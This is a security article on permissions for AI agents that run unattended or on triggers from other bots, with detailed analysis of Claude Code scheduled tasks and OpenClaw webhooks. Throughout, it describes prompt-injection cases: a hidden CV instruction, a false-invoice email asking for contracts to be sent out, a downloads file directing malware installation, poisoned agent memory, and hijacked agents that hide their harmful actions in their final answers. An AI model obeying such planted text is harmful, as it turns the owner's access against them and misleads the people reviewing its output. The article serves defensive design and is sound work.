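# Permissions for AI agents that run unattended or take messages from other bots

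## What an unattended agent is, and what is lost when nobody watches

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, defines agentic systems by their reliance on an AI model to interpret a situation and reason about it. An agent's tools determine what it can change. They are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or running a command. A connector is a link to an outside service such as email or Slack. Permissions set which tools the agent may use, which data it may use them on, and whether it must ask a person first.

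Early users of AI agents typed a request and stayed to see what happened. Now a timer, a web service or another bot can start an agent while its owner is asleep, and permissions that suited supervised use may be far too broad.

### Turns and triggers

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how most agents work. The agent receives a system message, which sets out its role and tools, and then a task. It reasons about the current state, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or hits a limit. A turn lasts from the arrival of the input until the agent stops, and may include one tool call or dozens.

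A trigger is whatever starts an agent's turn. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, the launch post for a scheduling feature in the company's coding agent, describes a job triggered by the clock. Every night at 2am, the agent takes the top bug from the issue tracker, attempts a fix and opens a draft for someone to review. Anthropic now calls such a saved job a scheduled task, and also lets a web call start one. For example, a monitoring tool can call the task's web address when errors pass a threshold and send the text of the alert along. A webhook is a web address that one service calls to tell another about an event, and a payload is the text or data that comes with a trigger. The remaining kind of trigger is a message from another bot. One agent posts a report in a shared channel, and the post starts a turn in a second agent, which may have no information about where the report's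 contents came from.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, like Anthropic, offer products with schedulers, according to *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents* (Levi, 2026), a post for the security vendor Mint Security.

An unattended turn is one that no person started live and that no person is watching. A turn can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, a Claude Code run may start on a schedule while its owner follows it live in a browser. If someone types a long job and goes to bed, a person started the run but nobody is watching it, and they lose most of the protection they would lose in an unattended turn.

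### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent can also be misled by what it reads. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model does.

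The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by building the query so that the database engine never treats the form's text as a command. David C argues that no such fix can be applied to language models. The developer's instructions and the stranger's CV reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Training and labelling can make the model less likely to obey instructions in the CV, but he doubts that they will ever make it impossible. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use any tool the model has.

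That advice recalls a problem that computer scientists had already named by the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a system directory. It kept usage statistics there, so the operators gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one user entered that file's name. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

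The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler had it for an unrelated reason and used it for him. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters", its operators and its user, and cannot keep their authority separate. He rejects the obvious fixes because forbidding the compiler to write debugging output to that directory would block users with a legitimate reason to send output there, and checking for the billing file's name would miss other sensitive files. He instead proposes a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file would have no such token to give the compiler.

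*Agentao* (2026), a design for controlling agents on a user's own machine, restates the problem for language models: the model uses a legitimate capability for a person or purpose that nobody intended. For example, if an agent can read its owner's mail and also send mail, a stranger with no access to the account can use the owner's access by emailing instructions that the agent follows. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because a model cannot reliably tell which part of its input asked for an action, whereas a programmer could at least make Hardy's compiler declare whose authority it was using for each write. He passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

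### What goes when the person goes

Prompt injection works even when a user is watching the agent. The user's absence removes several safeguards that would have limited the damage.

The most obvious loss is approval. In a live session, the agent can stop before a risky step and let a person decide with the details on screen, though a tired person may approve without reading them. An unattended agent runs on standing permission. Someone grants it once, for a whole class of actions they haven't yet seen, and it applies to every later run. Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, guidance from a maker of workplace AI software, says that its scheduled agents run from start to finish with no confirmation. The company therefore moves control to the set-up stage. Administrators choose which tools may write without approval, and agent builders should fix the destination of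 every write, for instance one named Slack channel and never "everyone in the thread".

Standing permissions also tend to grow. Levi describes a job that fails at 2am because it lacks a permission; its author adds it in the morning and never removes it. He has no data on how often this happens, and his employer stands to gain from the concern. Default settings can also broaden permissions. Anthropic includes all of a user's connectors in a new scheduled task unless the user removes them, and the agent can write through them as well as read.

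Agents also keep their permissions after their work ends. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from another vendor, Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents at its customers over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their access. Some of those were surely quarterly jobs between runs, but that does not explain the 44% that had been idle for 180 days.

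A person who sees an agent open the wrong folder can also interrupt it, even if no rule forbids opening that folder. When nobody is watching, only automatic checks remain, and they are limited to problems somebody foresaw. Products differ in whether they pause for approval during a run, and they change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic told users to expect no approval prompts during a run, but under its current rules some runs do halt and wait for an answer. Such a halt prevents harm only when the software has recognised the action as doubtful.

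When nobody watches an agent, people also discover harm later. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, which generally meant that the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users mostly see the final answer, since the full record of tool calls is too long and tangled to check by eye. After an overnight run, people may read only the final answer, or only the run's status in a list of past runs. Anthropic warns that "succeeded" in its list means the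 session ended without a reported failure, and that the agent may not have done the work.

A regular run is also predictable. It reads the same inbox or issue list at the same hour, so an outsider can reach the agent by leaving text there beforehand, even when no user is at work. Glean tells agent authors to avoid inboxes as inputs unless they trust the company's filters, and to limit web searches to known sites. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports a case from October 2026 in which researchers at Forever Security found a file in the Downloads folder on a customer's machine, of a type that coding agents treat as instructions. It looked like engineering notes, but it directed the agent to install malware and give away login tokens. The researchers stopped it before it did meaningful damage. They suspect that a browser saved the file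 from a compromised website, which can happen without a click, but they could not confirm it.

Finally, a bad run can affect the next one. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the agent OpenClaw, lists persistent memory among the features that separate autonomous agents from simpler applications. An agent that works every night needs notes on what it has already done. If an instruction planted in an email gets into those notes, the next run finds it in the agent's own records, and deleting the original email does not remove it. The instruction has lost its provenance, the record of who wrote it. Researchers have shown that this kind of attack works. Poisoned memory was one of four attacks on agents that Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, collected from a ten-day period in July.

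### The arithmetic of repetition

A scheduler also multiplies the number of tries. Suppose each run has a chance *p* of following a planted instruction, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance that one run escapes is 1 − *p*, the chance that all *n* runs escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one success for the attacker is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per run (*p*) | Nightly for 30 days | Nightly for a year | Hourly for a year |
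|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 97% | nearly 100% |

These values of *p* are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real one. It is the chance that planted text is present on a given night, multiplied by the chance that the agent then obeys it. If planted text appears one night in a hundred and the agent obeys it one time in ten, *p* is 0.1%.

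Laboratory tests measure only how often agents obey injected instructions. In the competition, attack success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound, since the attackers could see the conversation they were breaking into. Newer models do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, showing that 0.2% of single attempts succeeded on one benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but if each scenario counts as one trial, 129 are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 2%, which is worse than the bottom row of the table.

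Independence is the weaker assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate as 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and first published in January 2025, describes an older experiment where the formula also predicts too high a rate. Staff repeated each of five attacks 25 times on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula gives almost exactly 100%.

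The likely reason is that some planted texts work more reliably than others. If one text in ten always works and the other nine never do, the average *p* is 10%. But a text that fails on Monday will fail all year, so the yearly risk from a text picked at random is still 10%. Whenever texts differ in this way, putting the average *p* into the formula overstates what repeating one text can achieve.

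Real attackers, however, can change the text. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for that same model, the highest success rate rose from 11% to 81%. An attacker who sees what a nightly job produces can learn from each failure, and an instruction that gets into the agent's notes makes success more likely in every later run. Both effects make the risk higher than the formula predicts. The table is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows why a failure rate that seems negligible in one watched session should worry someone who schedules 365 unwatched ones.

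### Who starts it, whose words count, what it may do

People discussing agent permissions often conflate three questions: who may start a turn, whose instructions count in it, and what the agent may do before it stops.

A monitoring tool may call an agent when errors pile up. A secret token can establish that the call came from the tool, which settles who may start the agent's turn. Help Net Security reports that 22.9% of the agents Arrakis examined had at least one trigger without adequate protection of this sort. But even a genuine alert may quote an error message containing words that a stranger typed into a web form. Whether the agent should obey those words depends on whose instructions count, which the token doesn't settle. If the agent does obey them, the damage depends on what it is allowed to do. It could range from wasted time, if the agent can only read logs and open a draft, to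 an outage, if it can change the live system.

Hardy's compiler passes the first test, because the user was entitled to run it and to name an output file. The problem was that the compiler used the operators' authority to write to the file he chose.

Messages between bots make the mix-up even easier. A rule that lets bot A message bot B only allows A to start a turn in B. It does not establish whether A wrote the message or is passing on a stranger's text, and B acts with its own credentials either way. Some agents in the Arrakis data could hand tasks to others this way, and got back results produced with permissions they did not have themselves.

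## Claude Code's scheduled tasks: a saved prompt that cannot give consent

Anthropic launched cloud scheduled tasks for Claude Code in April 2026 as "routines", and in November they were still a research preview. The product has separate rules for who may start a run, whose words count during the run, and what the agent may do. Anthropic changed several of these rules between May and November.

### One run, from alert to draft

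Anthropic gives alert triage as a typical use. A monitoring tool calls the agent when errors pile up, and the agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix. The engineer on call can then review that fix instead of starting from scratch.

The owner sets up the task by saving a prompt, choosing the code repositories the agent will work in, and adding connectors and at least one trigger. A trigger can be a schedule that runs the task as often as once an hour, or an event on GitHub, where many teams keep their code. For example, the task can start when someone opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the main code.

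In the triage example, the monitoring tool makes a web call, which opens a new session on Anthropic's servers, or on the organisation's own if it has set that up. Every task that accepts such calls has its own web address and bearer token, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, the caller may add up to 65,536 characters of text, enough for a long error log.

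The session begins with a fresh copy of the repository. The agent can run commands there, call its connectors and use any skills (saved instructions for a particular kind of work) in the repository. To investigate the alert, it fetches the stack trace, which lists the code that was running when the error occurred, and compares it with recent changes. It puts its fix on a separate branch (a parallel version of the code) and opens a draft pull request that links to the alert.

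By default, the task's environment lets the agent connect directly only to package registries, cloud providers' interfaces and common development sites. Connectors are exempt because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so an agent with an email connector can still send data out even if the owner blocks every website. The default list also leaves a gap because anyone can rent storage from a large cloud provider, so allowing the agent to contact the provider does little to control who receives the data.

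Whatever the agent does appears under the owner's name. Its pull requests come from the owner's GitHub account, and its Slack messages come from the owner's Slack account. Neither a colleague nor another agent reading the channel can tell from the account name that the agent wrote the message.

Each run normally starts a new session, so an instruction planted in Monday's alert is not in Tuesday's conversation. It may still survive in anything the agent saved, such as a file on a branch. Tasks in a Claude Code project, however, can continue an old thread.

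### An assignment without approval

Anthropic has the agent carry out its saved prompt as its assignment, because an agent that treated the prompt as suspicious text would never start work. But Anthropic adds that the prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run".

The rule exists because a task's trigger shows that someone with access to the account stored the prompt earlier, but not whether the owner is present or would agree to what the agent proposes after reading the error log.

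In a live session, a user can give approval by typing it. New cloud runs usually start in auto mode, where a second model, the approval classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. If a live user writes that Claude may overwrite the history of a particular branch, Anthropic lets the classifier treat that message as approval. Under the saved-prompt rule, the same sentence in a scheduled task does not count as approval. Without this rule, an owner could approve a destructive action in May that the agent carries out in September, in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

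The rule doesn't change the permission the owner has already given by choosing the repositories and connectors, though. Much of the agent's ordinary work needs no further approval, so the rule matters only when the agent reaches an action that somebody would have to approve.

If the bearer token leaks, whoever has it can start the task but can't edit its prompt, so every run begins with the owner's assignment. Starting the task also doesn't approve the actions the agent takes later. If the agent reaches a step that needs a person's answer, the run waits until someone opens it and answers. Calling the task again only starts another run, which will probably stop at the same place.

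Anthropic also says that a stolen token gives no access to account data or to other tasks. That is true of the token, but the agent it starts may be able to read a lot through the owner's connectors. The thief can get anything out of those connectors only if the agent follows the thief's instructions, which makes the agent a possible confused deputy.

### Text from whoever holds the token

A caller can try to give Claude instructions through the text field. Anthropic puts the caller's text in a block labelled as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. If the saved prompt never mentions the block, Claude should treat the text as background. An owner who wants Claude to act on the text must say so in the saved prompt, for instance by telling it to investigate the alert described in the block. The same label goes on any text supplied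 with "Run now", the button for starting a task by hand.

If a task never opts in, a leaked token should be mostly a nuisance. Anthropic limits each task to 30 such calls an hour, so a thief could start up to 720 runs a day. These runs would use up the owner's subscription allowance, and they would cost money if the organisation has agreed to pay for usage beyond that allowance.

But the label is also text that a model reads, so it makes obedience less likely without ruling it out. If the thief rewrites his text each time, and the model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of obeying it on each run, he has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in a day. He can't read the sessions he starts, which makes it harder to learn from failures. If the task opens pull requests on a public repository, he can read those instead.

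An alert-triage task has to opt in, because without the alert it has nothing to investigate. The wording of the opt-in matters a lot. The owner can write "investigate the alert in the block" to have the agent use the text as evidence, but writing "do what the alert asks" lets whoever wrote the alert decide what the agent does.

Even with the careful wording, false evidence can still mislead the agent. Someone could forge an alert saying that a login check is locking out paying customers. The alert doesn't have to include any instruction that the agent could refuse. If the agent believes the alert, it may draft a change that weakens the check while doing exactly what its owner asked.

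The label covers only the text that came with the call. The stack trace the agent fetches afterwards is handled like any other material it reads during a run, even if it contains a stranger's words.

### When the trigger changes the permission

In one case, involving artifacts (pages that Claude writes and publishes for the user), the kind of trigger decides whether Claude must ask before acting. This applies only in Accept edits mode, where Claude can edit files in its working folder without asking.

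In that mode, Anthropic lets Claude publish a new artifact without asking if a schedule or "Run now" started the run, but Claude must ask first if an API call or a GitHub event started it. Only the owner can see a new artifact until they share it. Claude always asks if the page itself would be able to do things such as call connectors.

Scheduled and "Run now" runs can also update an existing artifact without asking, under stricter conditions. The owner must be able to edit the page, the page must not be public, and people the owner has shared it with must not automatically see each new version. According to Anthropic's changelog, these runs gained permission to update artifacts on 17 September 2026 and to publish new private ones on 6 October.

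The distinction probably exists because the owner decides when a scheduled or manual run starts, whereas an outside system decides when an API or GitHub run starts and often supplies text with it. But the trigger is only a rough guide to whose words the agent will read. A nightly task that goes through a public issue tracker may read far more text from strangers than a task called by the company's own deployment script. Similarly, Anthropic labels text supplied with "Run now" as untrusted, yet lets the resulting run publish without asking first.

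This rule will affect few runs. It does not apply in auto mode, where Claude publishes once the classifier allows it, regardless of what triggered the run. A run uses Accept edits mode only if it was launched in that mode and auto mode is unavailable, for example because the organisation has turned it off.

### The defaults, and how they moved from May to November

Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* is the user guide as of the end of May. Anthropic still described the same controls in July but had changed most of them by November, some for safety and others for convenience.

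| Control | May and July 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval during a run | No prompts | The classifier reviews actions, and some runs stop to ask | Tighter |
| Text sent with an API call | Passed along with the saved prompt, with no label mentioned | In a block labelled untrusted, with an opt-in | Tighter |
| Branches the agent may change | Only its own, unless the owner switched the limit off | Its own unless the prompt names another; GitHub's rules set the limit | Looser |
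| Code at the start of a pull-request run | The repository's default branch | The pull request's latest commit, if it is in the task's first repository | Looser |
| Connectors in a new task | All included | All included, with a warning in one set-up route | Slightly tighter |
| Direct network access | Package registries, cloud providers and development sites | The same kinds of site | None |
| Number of runs | Daily cap per account | Hourly limits for each way of starting a run | Looser for bursts |

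The connector default is the easiest to overlook. The current web form lists the included connectors on a tab under "Advanced settings", so an owner who fills in only the main fields never sees them. Since 3 November, Anthropic has warned people who create a task from the command line if it includes connectors they didn't ask for, and explained how to remove them, but only after the task already has them. Starting with no connectors and adding those the job needs would take the owner a minute longer, but an oversight would then cause a failed run instead of an exposed mailbox.

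The starting code matters most for agents that review pull requests. In July, these runs started from the default branch, the main version that the team had already accepted. They now start from the pull request's head commit, the latest version its author has proposed. The change is sensible because a reviewer needs that code. But the agent can use skills from the repository it has copied, and the proposed version may add or alter skills. If the agent loads skills from that version, the pull request's author can supply the agent's guidance as well as the code under review.

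An owner can get some protection by filtering the trigger to pull requests with a particular label, so that nothing runs until a maintainer has looked at the request and added the label. This is especially useful on a public repository, where strangers can propose changes.

The branch rule loosened most clearly. In May and July the agent could push (upload) its work only to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless the owner lifted the restriction for that repository. Anthropic said the restriction kept tasks from accidentally modifying important branches. The agent still uses a "claude/" branch by default, but the saved prompt can now specify a different one. Anthropic tells owners to set any firm limit in GitHub.

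Little has changed for a team that already protects its main branch in GitHub, but a developer working alone on an unprotected repository has lost a restriction that applied automatically. GitHub's rules may not stop the agent either, because it pushes with the owner's access and can bypass any rule the owner can. The classifier is a weak substitute in this case because its default rules allow pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the main branch, although it still checks the content of each push.

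The result is tighter in some ways and looser in others. In July a hijacked agent could send messages through any included connector without review, and now a classifier checks many such actions. But the old branch limit held regardless of what the agent had read, whereas the classifier can misclassify an action.

Anthropic has loosened the run limits to make scheduled tasks more convenient. At launch, it allowed between 5 and 25 runs a day, depending on the subscription, before extra charges. One task can now accept 30 API calls in an hour. That suits a busy monitoring system, but it also gives anyone with a stolen token more attempts.

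Some smaller changes show how awkward it is to ask an absent owner questions. On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that asked before Claude sent the account's email address over the network. Six days later, the company narrowed the check and made it refuse instead of ask, partly so that scheduled runs would no longer stop at the question. In September, it had removed a start-up notice that told users when a one-off task had run since their last session. Owners now have to look in the task's history to find the run.

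### The alert-triage task with one setting changed at a time

In a cautious version of the alert-triage task, the saved prompt instructs the agent to investigate the alert in the labelled block and open a draft pull request. The task runs in auto mode with one repository, one connector to the error tracker, and the default network limits. The repository's main branch accepts only changes that a second person has approved, and the owner cannot bypass that rule.

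If someone steals the token and sends a forged alert that completely fools the agent, the likely result is a bad draft on a separate branch, which the engineer on call should reject. The draft could still do some harm, because many teams run automated tests on every new branch, and those tests execute the agent's code before anyone reads it. Anthropic's classifier is set by default to block changes that would send secrets out of the repository when they run. Apart from the risk of running the code in tests, the damage is mostly wasted time, provided that the engineer reads the draft with some suspicion.

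Removing the opt-in from the prompt makes the forged alert far less likely to work, but it also disables the task. The agent would treat genuine alerts as background too, so it would have no particular error to investigate.

Leaving every connector in place is more serious, because the fooled agent may then be able to email customer records or post in Slack under the owner's name. The classifier may stop it, but the engineer's review won't, because the engineer sees only the draft pull request and may never learn that a message also went out.

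Replacing the API trigger with a nightly schedule removes the token that could be stolen, but the agent must then collect the alerts itself through the error tracker. The alert text no longer arrives in the labelled block, so a stranger's words in an error message reach the agent without the label's warning. The fix may also come almost a day late. For an urgent fault, most companies would reasonably prefer to use the API call and protect the token.

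With auto mode off, the outcome depends on the mode in which the run was launched. In Manual mode, Claude asks before most edits and commands, so an alert at 3am might produce only a question that nobody sees until morning. This protects the code, but the task loses its main benefit. Auto mode can also stop and wait, but typically only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total.

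The monitoring tool may be set to call again if it receives no reply. Anthropic then starts a second session, because the service cannot recognise a repeated request, and the engineer may find two drafts for one fault. A duplicate draft is harmless, but duplication would matter if each run sent a message to customers or restarted a server.

The most dangerous single change is to the last line of the prompt. Suppose the owner tells the agent to push its fix straight to the main branch, because waiting for a reviewer at night seems pointless. GitHub refuses the push because the branch accepts only approved changes, and the task fails safely. On a repository without that protection, the push can go through, and the forged alert has then changed the code the company uses. In July, the owner would first have had to turn off Claude Code's branch limit on a separate settings tab, but Anthropic has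 since changed this so that a sentence in the prompt is enough.

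## OpenClaw's webhooks: a trusted caller carrying untrusted text

Someone who steals the token for a Claude Code task can start only the assignment its owner saved, but in OpenClaw a caller with a valid token can also write the assignment. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own machine and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its Gateway program stays on all the time to receive messages, run the agent's turns and send replies.

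### One trusted operator

The agent can run commands, read and write files, and message people. By default it runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. Everyone who can message an agent can use its tools, so each Gateway should serve only one person or a team whose members trust each other.

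OpenClaw tells owners to decide who may talk to the agent and then limit where it can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. Most chat channels handle the first step automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the Gateway doesn't process the message.

OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past an access check, a tool rule or a sandbox (which isolates commands from the rest of the machine). If a model follows instructions in hostile text but uses only the tools its owner gave it, OpenClaw doesn't count that as a flaw in the software. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it leaves the owner responsible for choosing which tools the agent has when it reads text from strangers.

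### Two ways in, and a heartbeat

Webhooks are off by default. Once the owner turns them on, another service can call the Gateway with a secret token. OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks* describes two main addresses, one for waking an agent and one for giving it a task.

A call to the wake address adds an event to the agent's main session, its continuing conversation with the owner. The agent handles these events during a heartbeat, a periodic turn in which it checks whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw runs a heartbeat every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The owner can leave a checklist for the heartbeat in a file. A wake call requests an immediate heartbeat unless the caller chooses to wait for the next scheduled one.

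A call to the agent address starts a separate turn with a message that the caller writes. This turn normally gets a fresh session, so the agent doesn't see the owner's earlier conversation. The caller can also choose a chat recipient for the answer and a model from those the owner allows.

A fresh session separates conversations, but the agent keeps its usual tools and files. If the same agent runs both, an instruction planted in an isolated turn can therefore do as much damage as one in the main session. OpenClaw can also add the isolated turn's result to the main session as an event if the caller names no recipient and leaves announcements on.

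### A valid token and a stranger's email

OpenClaw's Gmail integration uses two tokens. When mail arrives, Google's notification service calls a small program, the watcher, which checks the first token. The watcher then forwards the mail to the Gateway using the second token. OpenClaw starts an isolated turn for each message and by default includes up to 20,000 bytes of the message's text.

Suppose an email that looks like a supplier's invoice includes a request for the agent to send recent contracts to an outside address. Both tokens are valid, because Google's service did call the watcher and the watcher did call the Gateway, but neither token shows who wrote the email. OpenClaw's *Configuration* states that a hook token grants access but is "not an authenticated sender identity".

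Email also bypasses the check that protects the chat channels. A stranger who messages the agent on WhatsApp would get a pairing code, but if the same stranger emails the owner, the agent reads the message immediately. The watcher skips spam, so Google's spam filter may be the only check that keeps an unknown sender's email from reaching the agent.

Unless the owner chooses another agent, the mail goes to the default agent, with whatever tools it has. OpenClaw recommends a separate reader agent with few or no tools, which summarises untrusted mail for the main agent. If the reader cannot send files, it cannot send the contracts in response to the false invoice. But the Gmail set-up command configures only the connection, so an owner who runs only that command has a working mail hook and no restricted reader. Even with a reader, the planted request may reach the main agent in the summary,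 since OpenClaw lets agents message each other by default.

An owner can also keep the email's text out of the call. OpenClaw supports custom addresses, where a rule called a mapping turns a service's payload into a wake event or an agent turn. The mapping can run code that replaces the email with a fixed sentence, such as "New email received", or drops the event so that no turn starts. Instructions in the email can't override that code, but the protection ends once the agent opens the inbox to see what arrived.

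### The wrapper and the limits on callers

OpenClaw puts markers around text from outside and, in most cases, adds a security notice for the model. Mint Security calls this wrapper OpenClaw's primary defence against injection from external sources and considers the idea sound. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that the wrapping code also removes strings that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's message, so an email can't use them to pass off its text as a system message. But the markers and notice, like Claude Code's untrusted label, only help if the model follows them. OpenClaw warns that wrapping doesn't remove any of the agent's tools.

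The `allowUnsafeExternalContent` setting removes the wrapper for a mapping, for Gmail turns or for a scheduled job. OpenClaw used to permit this in its guidance for "trusted internal sources". The project now recommends it only for brief, tightly limited debugging, and tells owners to distrust payloads even from systems they control. The newer advice is better because an internal source can carry text from outsiders, such as the tickets customers write in a company's own ticket system.

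Other settings limit what a caller can choose:

- **Agent:** A caller may pick any agent on the Gateway unless the owner lists the permitted ones. An owner who sets up a restricted reader but leaves this list empty of any entry for it, or never creates the list, has not confined callers to the reader.
- **Session:** Callers can't choose a session by default. If the owner allows it, a caller can add text to an existing conversation, so OpenClaw advises limiting the choice to sessions whose names begin with a set prefix.
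- **Token:** The hook token should differ from the Gateway's own token or password, which gives access to the operator's controls. If the two are the same, the Gateway logs a warning but still starts.

None of these settings limits the agent's tools, and neither does turning off announcements. The Gateway then stops posting the result, but an agent with a messaging tool can still send messages. The owner has to restrict the tools in the agent's own configuration. The list of allowed models also matters. OpenClaw warns that smaller and older models are easier to steer, and someone with a stolen token could pick the weakest one available.

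### Can the caller have full trust and the text none?

In March 2026, OpenClaw's *docs(hooks): clarify trust model and audit guidance* added a blunter instruction to the project's documentation, telling owners to treat token holders "as full-trust callers for the hook ingress surface" while still treating payloads as untrusted. It also said that the token was not "a separate non-owner auth boundary". The September guide no longer includes this wording.

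The two positions are consistent for email, because the owner trusts the watcher to start turns and deliver mail accurately but distrusts the people who wrote the mail.

They fit less well when the caller writes the message. In July, OpenClaw gave "Summarize inbox" as an example of a message to the agent address. The caller wants the agent to follow that instruction, but the Gateway wraps it as untrusted text. If the model treated everything in the wrapper only as information, it would have no task. Claude Code avoids this problem by keeping the owner's saved prompt separate from the caller's text. An OpenClaw owner can do something similar by writing the task into a mapping's template, so the service supplies only the details.

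The remark about a "non-owner" boundary is harder to defend. It suggests that a turn started with the hook token may as well have the owner's powers. It is prudent for an owner to assume this after the token leaks, but if the software followed the same rule, a stranger's email could reach owner-only tools whenever the model obeyed it. The project treats that outcome as a flaw in its security advisories.

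### Turns that ran with the owner's authority

When a chat message arrives, OpenClaw can check whether the owner sent it before allowing owner-only tools. A heartbeat has no sender, so OpenClaw has to decide whose authority the turn gets. Between March and May 2026, the project fixed four flaws in how it assigned authority to heartbeats and webhook runs.

| What went wrong | Severity (0 to 10) | Affected versions | Fixed in |
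|---|---|---|---|
| A heartbeat inherited owner status and bypassed the sandbox | Critical, 9.0 | Up to 2026.3.28 | 2026.3.31 |
| A heartbeat could keep owner status after receiving untrusted results from a background command | Medium, 6.0, or critical, 9.1 | From 2026.3.31, before 2026.4.10 | 2026.4.10 |
| A heartbeat could keep owner-like status after a webhook delivered an untrusted wake event | Critical, 9.1 | From 2026.4.7, before 2026.4.14 | 2026.4.14 |
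| A webhook run could use a bundled command-line program with access to owner-only tools | High, 8.4 | Before 2026.5.20 | 2026.5.20 |

Averlon's *GHSA-g5cg-8x5w-7jpm* covers the sandbox flaw, and Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains the wake-event flaw. OpenClaw already had a check that removed owner status from heartbeats with untrusted content, but it skipped webhook events. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43566* rates this flaw 9.1. According to Miggo, the repaired code looks through the events waiting for the heartbeat and removes owner status from the turn if any are marked untrusted.

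That repair follows the rule of thumb David C passed on about lowering a model's privileges. But it probably has a drawback, because one untrusted notification could also take owner-only tools away from routine work due in the same heartbeat.

The two scores for the background-command flaw rest on different assumptions about the attacker. OSV's *GHSA-g375-h3v6-4873* (2026) gives 6.0, assuming the attacker already has some access and can alter data but not read it. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.3.31 < 2026.4.10* gives 9.1, assuming the attacker needs no prior access and can both read and alter data. The higher score is more plausible for an agent whose background commands fetch text from strangers.

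This flaw first appeared in the same release that fixed the sandbox bypass, which suggests that the repair was incomplete. VulnCheck classifies it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Such a list can fail whenever developers overlook a type of event or add a new one. A safer design would start every heartbeat and webhook run without owner status and grant it only for types of event that developers have approved. If they missed one, the system would block some legitimate work instead of giving a stranger the owner's tools.

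An attacker could exploit the last flaw in the table only if webhooks were on and the attacker had a valid token. According to Corgea, the program had owner-level access when it should have had a scope suited to webhooks. OffSeq's *GHSA-6fvr-66p3-3qj4* lists the fixed version and advises owners who don't need webhooks to turn them off.

### When a summary loses its label

OpenClaw could also lose track of which text was untrusted. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) describes how the output of an isolated run started by a webhook could enter the main session as a trusted system event. An agent might summarise a stranger's email in an isolated run, then receive the summary in its main session labelled as if it came from OpenClaw itself.

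The project rated this flaw low because it didn't directly bypass the sandbox or the tool rules, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) gives it a medium score of 6.3. Version 2026.4.20 fixed it by keeping the untrusted label on the output. The low rating may understate the risk in releases from 2026.4.14 until the fix, when the heartbeat relied on untrusted labels to decide when to remove owner status. A missing label could have left that status in place, though the project doesn't report that this happened.

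Wake events had a similar problem. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), an advisory of 9 April, treats it as a flaw that text from wake calls could reach the model as a trusted system message. In September, OpenClaw still described a wake event as "a trusted notification" and told owners to send only short text that they control. "The import has finished" meets that condition, but a notification that quotes an email's subject line doesn't, because the email's sender chose those words. They would enter the main session without the wrapper or a separate session to contain them.

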